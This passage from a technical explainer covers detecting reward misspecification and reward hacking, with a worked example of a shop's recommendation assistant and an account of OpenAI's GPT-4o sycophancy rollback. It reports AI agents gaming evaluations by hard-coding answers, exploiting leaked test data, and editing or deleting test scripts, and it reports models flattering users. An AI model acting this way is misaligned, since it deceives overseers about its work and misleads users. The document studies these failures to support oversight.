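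An AI judge did better at finding cheating. Across the Codex and Claude Code runs on all the problems, GPT-5 found 10 of 12 confirmed cases and wrongly flagged 3 of the other 296 runs. Both misses involved a problem with an incorrect test. The researchers concluded that hidden tests added little to a good judge, but noted that METR found a higher false-alarm rate, 4.6%, on more complex tasks.

The check for edited files flagged one run in which Gemini had changed the testing script and several in which it had deleted the script after passing, but the submitted code was correct in all of these runs.

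These detection rates are probably too high. The researchers checked only a sample of the runs that no method had flagged, so their count of shortcuts would usually leave out any that escaped every method.

### Why the size of the drop matters

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted shortcuts in the data instead of the tests. AI agents had to build models that predicted values in a table. In one task, the public test data contained near-copies of the training data, so an agent could look up the answers. The researchers removed the shortcut from a hidden data set, and two AI judges decided whether the agent had cheated in each submission.

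In the task scored by accuracy, the median drop from public to hidden data was 0.250 for submissions judged to have cheated and 0.005 for the others. In the tasks scored by prediction error, the median increase in error was 1.005 for submissions judged to have cheated and 0.012 for the others.

Most honest submissions also did slightly worse on the hidden data. Flagging every submission whose score dropped would have caught 96% to 100% of the cheating, but also flagged 69% to 72% of the honest submissions. The agents repeatedly revised their models to improve the public score, so selection alone would produce some drop. The threshold for flagging a submission therefore needs to be above the drop expected from selection, and the medians suggest that the gap between honest and cheating submissions is easily wide enough for this.

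The separation may look cleaner than it is, because the judges saw the hidden scores before they decided who had cheated. This is why Prasad and colleagues call the result a coherence check.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

Detection and false-alarm rates also vary with the model and the task. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six AI models could find reward hacking in 5,021 labelled examples from six public datasets. Among the models that covered every dataset, the best two had false-alarm rates of 2.2% and 3.5%, while GPT-5 Nano's was 35.3%. The share of reward hacking that the four strongest models found was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets in which agents used tools over many steps. A detector that works well on single replies may therefore miss much more in long tasks.

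| Study and method | Reference | Type of error | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, distance from a trusted policy | Simulator's true reward, labelled by one researcher | Faulty rewards in simulations | Not reported (AUROC 45% to 89%) | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues, agent reading training logs | Planted bonus and an AI judge | Wording, tone, format and self-praise | 6 of 6 runs | Not reported |
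| Mahmoud and colleagues, verifier against panel | Three AI models | Wrongly credited criteria | Not reported | Not reported |
| Gabor and colleagues, hidden tests | Human review, mainly of flagged runs | Hard-coding and heuristics | 5 of 8 | 4 of 262 |
| Gabor and colleagues, GPT-5 as judge | Human review, mainly of flagged runs | Reward hacking in code | 10 of 12 | 3 of 296 |
| Prasad and colleagues, any drop on hidden data | Two AI judges | Planted shortcuts in data | 96% to 100% | 69% to 72% |
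| Quan and colleagues, AI models reading transcripts | Labels from people, AI models and fixed rules | Five types of reward hacking | Not reported (AUROC 82% to 96%) | 2% to 35% |

Only Gabor and colleagues relied mainly on people to decide what counted as an error. Wang and colleagues used people to check parts of their set-up, and Mahmoud and colleagues used experts to check their panel on other answers. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, the misleading policy that failed the test was also judged against an AI model, GPT-5. The human study in *RLHS* is closer to the shop's situation, because participants gave second ratings after learning the facts, but it compared only two models and measured neither rate.

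None of these studies gives both the false-alarm rate and the detection rate for a gap between a proxy and later human ratings. The shop can estimate them roughly from ratings it already has. It could split the earlier assistant's purchases at random, fit the calibration function to one half and test the other. Over many random splits, the test should reject about 5% of the time. The shop could then raise some four-star ratings to five in the test half and count how often the test rejects. This would check the arithmetic and the test's power to detect one simple error, but it can't show what happens when customers make the same mistake twice.

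## What to do when the test rejects

Suppose the shop's test rejects, with a mean residual of −0.15 stars. Before changing the reward, the shop has to find out whether the reward is misspecified. If the problem is the after-use survey, retraining the reward on those ratings would build the survey's errors into the reward.

### Checking everything else first

Checking the judgment, the sampling and the calibration before the reward makes sense, because the first three are easier to check and fix.

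To check the judgment, the shop can keep the earlier assistant running for a random share of customers and collect their after-use ratings in the same month. If the mean residual of those ratings is also about −0.15, the new assistant isn't the cause. Perhaps deliveries have become slower, or someone has reworded the survey. This comparison is rough, because with 400 ratings for each assistant the difference has a standard error of 0.085. If the shop has already set a limit on how harsh its customers could be, it can also check whether harshness within that limit would alone explain the shortfall.

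The shop should confirm that its software sampled purchases at random. It should also compare response rates with those in the calibration data, since unhappy customers may have become more likely to answer.

The calibration check covers points from earlier sections, such as whether the standard error includes the function's own error and whether the new scores fall within its range. Someone should also look at the raw numbers. *FAER* (2026), an audit of language-model training data, found that a confidence score was 0.55 in all 256 rows.

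A team that waits until the test rejects to look for reasons to dismiss the result will usually find one. It should write down its checks before the test. It should also run them on some of the tests that the reward passes, because a lenient survey can let a bad reward pass.

### Regressing residuals on features

If these checks find nothing, the shop can look for the kinds of reply that have the worst residuals. The mixture from the first section, r = αq + (1 − α)s, shows why this works. Solving it for the true quality q gives

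q = r/α − ((1 − α)/α)·s.

Among replies with the same score r, those with more of the spurious component s are worse. If α is 0.8, each extra unit of s means 0.25 less quality. The calibration function already allows for the usual amount of s at each score under the earlier assistant, so if the later rating measures q, the residual is

Y − f(r) = −((1 − α)/α)·(s − s₀(r)) + noise,

where s₀(r) is that usual amount. The mean residual becomes negative when the new assistant earns the same scores with more s.

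The shop doesn't know what s is, but it can measure candidates such as length, flattery and topic, and fit a weighted sum of them to the residuals. The sum should also include the star rating, because s₀ depends on it.

Suppose the earlier assistant's replies averaged 150 words and the new assistant's average 210. The shop finds

residual = −0.03 − 0.20·(words − 150)/100 + a star-rating term that averages zero.

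The extra 60 words account for 0.20 × 0.6 = 0.12 of the 0.15-star shortfall. This estimate is imprecise. If reply lengths have a standard deviation of 80 words, the slope has a standard error of about 0.075, and the 95% interval for length's contribution runs from 0.03 to 0.21 stars. Length can account for most of the average shortfall even though it explains only about 2% of the variation between customers and is nearly useless for predicting one person's rating.

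The shop should also fit this regression to the earlier assistant's cross-fitted residuals, which average about zero but can still vary with length. A similar slope would suggest that customers always overrated long replies and that the new assistant writes more of them. If there is no slope, the problem may be something specific to the new assistant's long replies, such as padding.

This step is still necessary when the scores agree well with human ratings. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated human and AI ratings of 120 short texts on a scale from 0 to 5 and built a preference for length into the AI ratings. The average AI and human ratings had a correlation of 0.88 and almost the same mean, and none of the usual reliability and agreement checks revealed the bias. Regressing the difference between the AI and human averages on length revealed it, with a slope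 of 0.23 points per standard deviation of length.

The shop shouldn't assume that length is the problem, or that AI judges always favour longer responses. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared six AI judges with people on two datasets. They started with 47 features, merged those that were strongly correlated and corrected for the number of tests. Relative to people, all six judges marked longer responses down, so penalising length would have moved them further from human opinion. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), controlling for length barely changed how well two AI judges agreed with people.

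### Finding the cause

The regression finds associations, which may not be causal, and Maia Polo and colleagues stress the same about their own estimates. Customers with complicated needs may get longer replies and be harder to satisfy, in which case shorter replies wouldn't help them. The longer replies may also be the more flattering ones. If length and flattery have a correlation of 0.8, including both in the regression raises the standard error of the length slope from 0.075 to 0.125, and the shop may not be able to tell which one matters.

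An experiment can separate them by changing one feature at a time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to add a feature such as padding, jargon or flattery. The model then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions in each pair had been rewritten. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the reward models' preferences conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was highest for vagueness and jargon, at over 50%. People preferred the flattering version about 50% of the time and the reward models about as often, but AI judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

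As with tone, the shop can have its assistant write a short and a long version of each recommendation, show each customer one at random, and collect both ratings. If length is the cause, the long version will get more stars without a matching rise in after-use ratings, so its residuals will be lower. Detecting a 0.20-star difference in residuals with 80% power takes about 565 customers per version.

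### Choosing a response

| Response | What it fixes | Evidence it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct the average | The average reported for this version | A random audit sample |
| Refit the calibration function | Predictions at each star level for this version | Enough after-use ratings of this version at each star level |
| Retrain the reward | What the next version learns | An experiment on the cause, then an audit of the next version |
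| Withhold the release | Customers' exposure to the problem | Signs that customers would be worse off, or too little data to rule out serious harm |

The first two responses make the shop's claims more accurate but don't change the assistant. Landesberg and Narayan's rule, to refit the function or withhold the claim, is also about what a developer can report. A new assistant can fall short of its predicted rating and still be better than the one it would replace, so whether to withhold the release depends on how the two compare.

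Retraining needs the most evidence because it can create a new fault. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on a reward with a penalty for length. Under the heaviest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither confidence nor accuracy changed when the researchers trained without the penalty. They conclude that training pressure moved from length to confidence. Some of the lost accuracy may have come from the shorter length.

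They also prove that no evaluation on a fixed set of existing outputs can always tell a successful repair from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the evaluator knows the true reward of every output. The newly trained policy may produce outputs unlike any in that set. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that its repair had worked. The shop therefore has to audit replies from the retrained assistant and track confidence and flattery as well as length.

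Retraining may also remove only part of the error. Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models on pairs in which the padded or flattering version was marked as worse, and the average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Sometimes it is enough to train less hard on the same reward. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* gives an example with three possible replies:

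| | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability before training | 49% | 49% | 2% |
| True acceptability | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Faulty reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Average acceptability is 0.743 before training. As λ approaches zero, the model comes to give the third reply every time, and the average falls to 0.4. With λ at 0.1, the same formula gives a higher average than before training, about 0.82, because training mostly moves probability from the second reply to the first.

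### Keeping a reserve of judgments

If the shop retrains its reward on 400 after-use ratings, it can't use those ratings to test the result, because the new reward will fit them partly by copying their random errors. Using ratings to choose between models causes the selection gap described earlier. In a simulated example from *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a developer compared 50 candidates on the same 200 test cases and reported an accuracy of 92%. On 200 unused cases, the accuracy was 86%.

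If developers use each result to design the next candidate, later candidates depend on the test data, and correcting for the number of candidates isn't enough. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) limit this dependence by telling the developer only whether a candidate passed. Ten pass-or-fail decisions have only 1,024 possible sequences, so a statistician can correct for all of them.

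The correction quickly becomes severe. With one candidate per round and an overall error limit of 5%, the first comparison has a limit of 1.25%. The tenth, if three candidates have passed by then, has a limit of about 0.00003%. In experiments with 200 rounds, up to 20.7% of the changes that other methods accepted were not real improvements, compared with none for this method. The method's final performance was almost as good as the best alternative's. But the experiments used test sets of 2,000 or 10,000 cases, far more than the shop's few hundred ratings.

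Fixed test sets can also run out. In *FAER*, earlier evaluations had used 973 of 1,319 mathematics problems, which left 346 for a final test that was meant to use 512. With the smaller sample, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about 22% larger.

The shop is better off because every new version brings new purchases. Before anyone sees the ratings, it can set aside a random third of customers and use their ratings only once, for the release decision. This reserve needs the 502 ratings calculated earlier, so the shop needs about 1,500 in total. It can use the other 1,000 for diagnosis and retraining.

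If the shop trains on thirty-day ratings, those ratings become the proxy, and the assistant may learn whatever keeps customers happy for thirty days. Thirty-day ratings from new customers would contain the same error, so the shop would need a different held-out judgment, such as an expert check against the product data or a rating after six months.

### Reporting estimates after a test

Correcting the calibrated prediction only when the test rejects, and reporting it unchanged when the test passes, makes the reported estimates misleading.

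Suppose the new assistant's true shortfall is 0.10 stars, the audit's standard error is 0.06, and the shop has enough calibration data to report its prediction with a margin of only 0.03 stars. The test passes about 62% of the time, and the shop then reports a prediction 0.10 stars too high, with an interval that excludes the true average. The other 38% of the time, the test rejects and the shop reports the corrected average. Only large measured shortfalls lead to a rejection, so the shortfalls it reports average 0.16 stars instead of 0.10. Overall, its "95%" intervals contain the true average only about 36% of the time.

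Guggenberger (2010), in *The Impact of a Hausman Pretest on the Asymptotic Size*, proves a general result of this kind. The analyst uses a Hausman test to choose between a precise but possibly biased estimator and a less precise one that avoids the bias, then tests a hypothesis about the coefficient. The size of this final test can approach 1, which means that in the worst case the analyst rejects a true hypothesis almost every time, even with a very large sample. The Hausman test often misses a small bias, and the precise estimator's standard error is so small that the missed bias looks like a significant effect.

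Guggenberger recommends using the estimator that avoids the bias, regardless of the Hausman test's result. *The impact of a Hausman pretest on the size* (2010) recommends the same for panel data, where that estimator is fixed effects. The shop would therefore always add the mean residual to the prediction and report the wider interval. In the example, the interval would then contain the true average 95% of the time. The shop can still use the test to decide whether to investigate.

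### The GPT-4o release

In April 2025, before releasing an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI faced a conflict between measured signals and human judgment. It released the update, then soon withdrew it because the model flattered users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes the decision to release. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

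OpenAI's offline evaluations were generally positive, and the small share of users who got the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they weren't explicitly testing for sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release evaluation that tracked it.

OpenAI decided to launch because of positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

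The A/B tests offered little protection because they included the same kind of thumbs ratings that OpenAI had added to the reward, so they probably shared the reward's bias towards agreement. The expert testers' impressions were closer to a held-out judgment, but they were informal, and OpenAI had no fixed rule for weighing them against the other results.

OpenAI has since said it will treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised to add evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and offer users an optional early trial. It doesn't specify in its account how strong a tester's concern must be to stop a launch.

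To fix a rule before seeing the A/B results, OpenAI would have had to settle that, along with what the testers would judge and how many replies they would read. For example, testers could have read replies without knowing which version wrote them and marked those that wrongly agreed with the user. If the old version did this in 10% of replies, 196 replies from each version would be enough to detect a rise to 20% with 80% power. Under the rule, a significant rise would have stopped the launch however much users liked the new version, and an unclear result would have meant reading more replies.

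We can't know whether such a rule would have stopped this launch. Some testers were more concerned about changes in tone and style, so OpenAI might have chosen the wrong question. It could have guarded against this by also requiring a blind comparison whenever testers raised a concern they couldn't explain.
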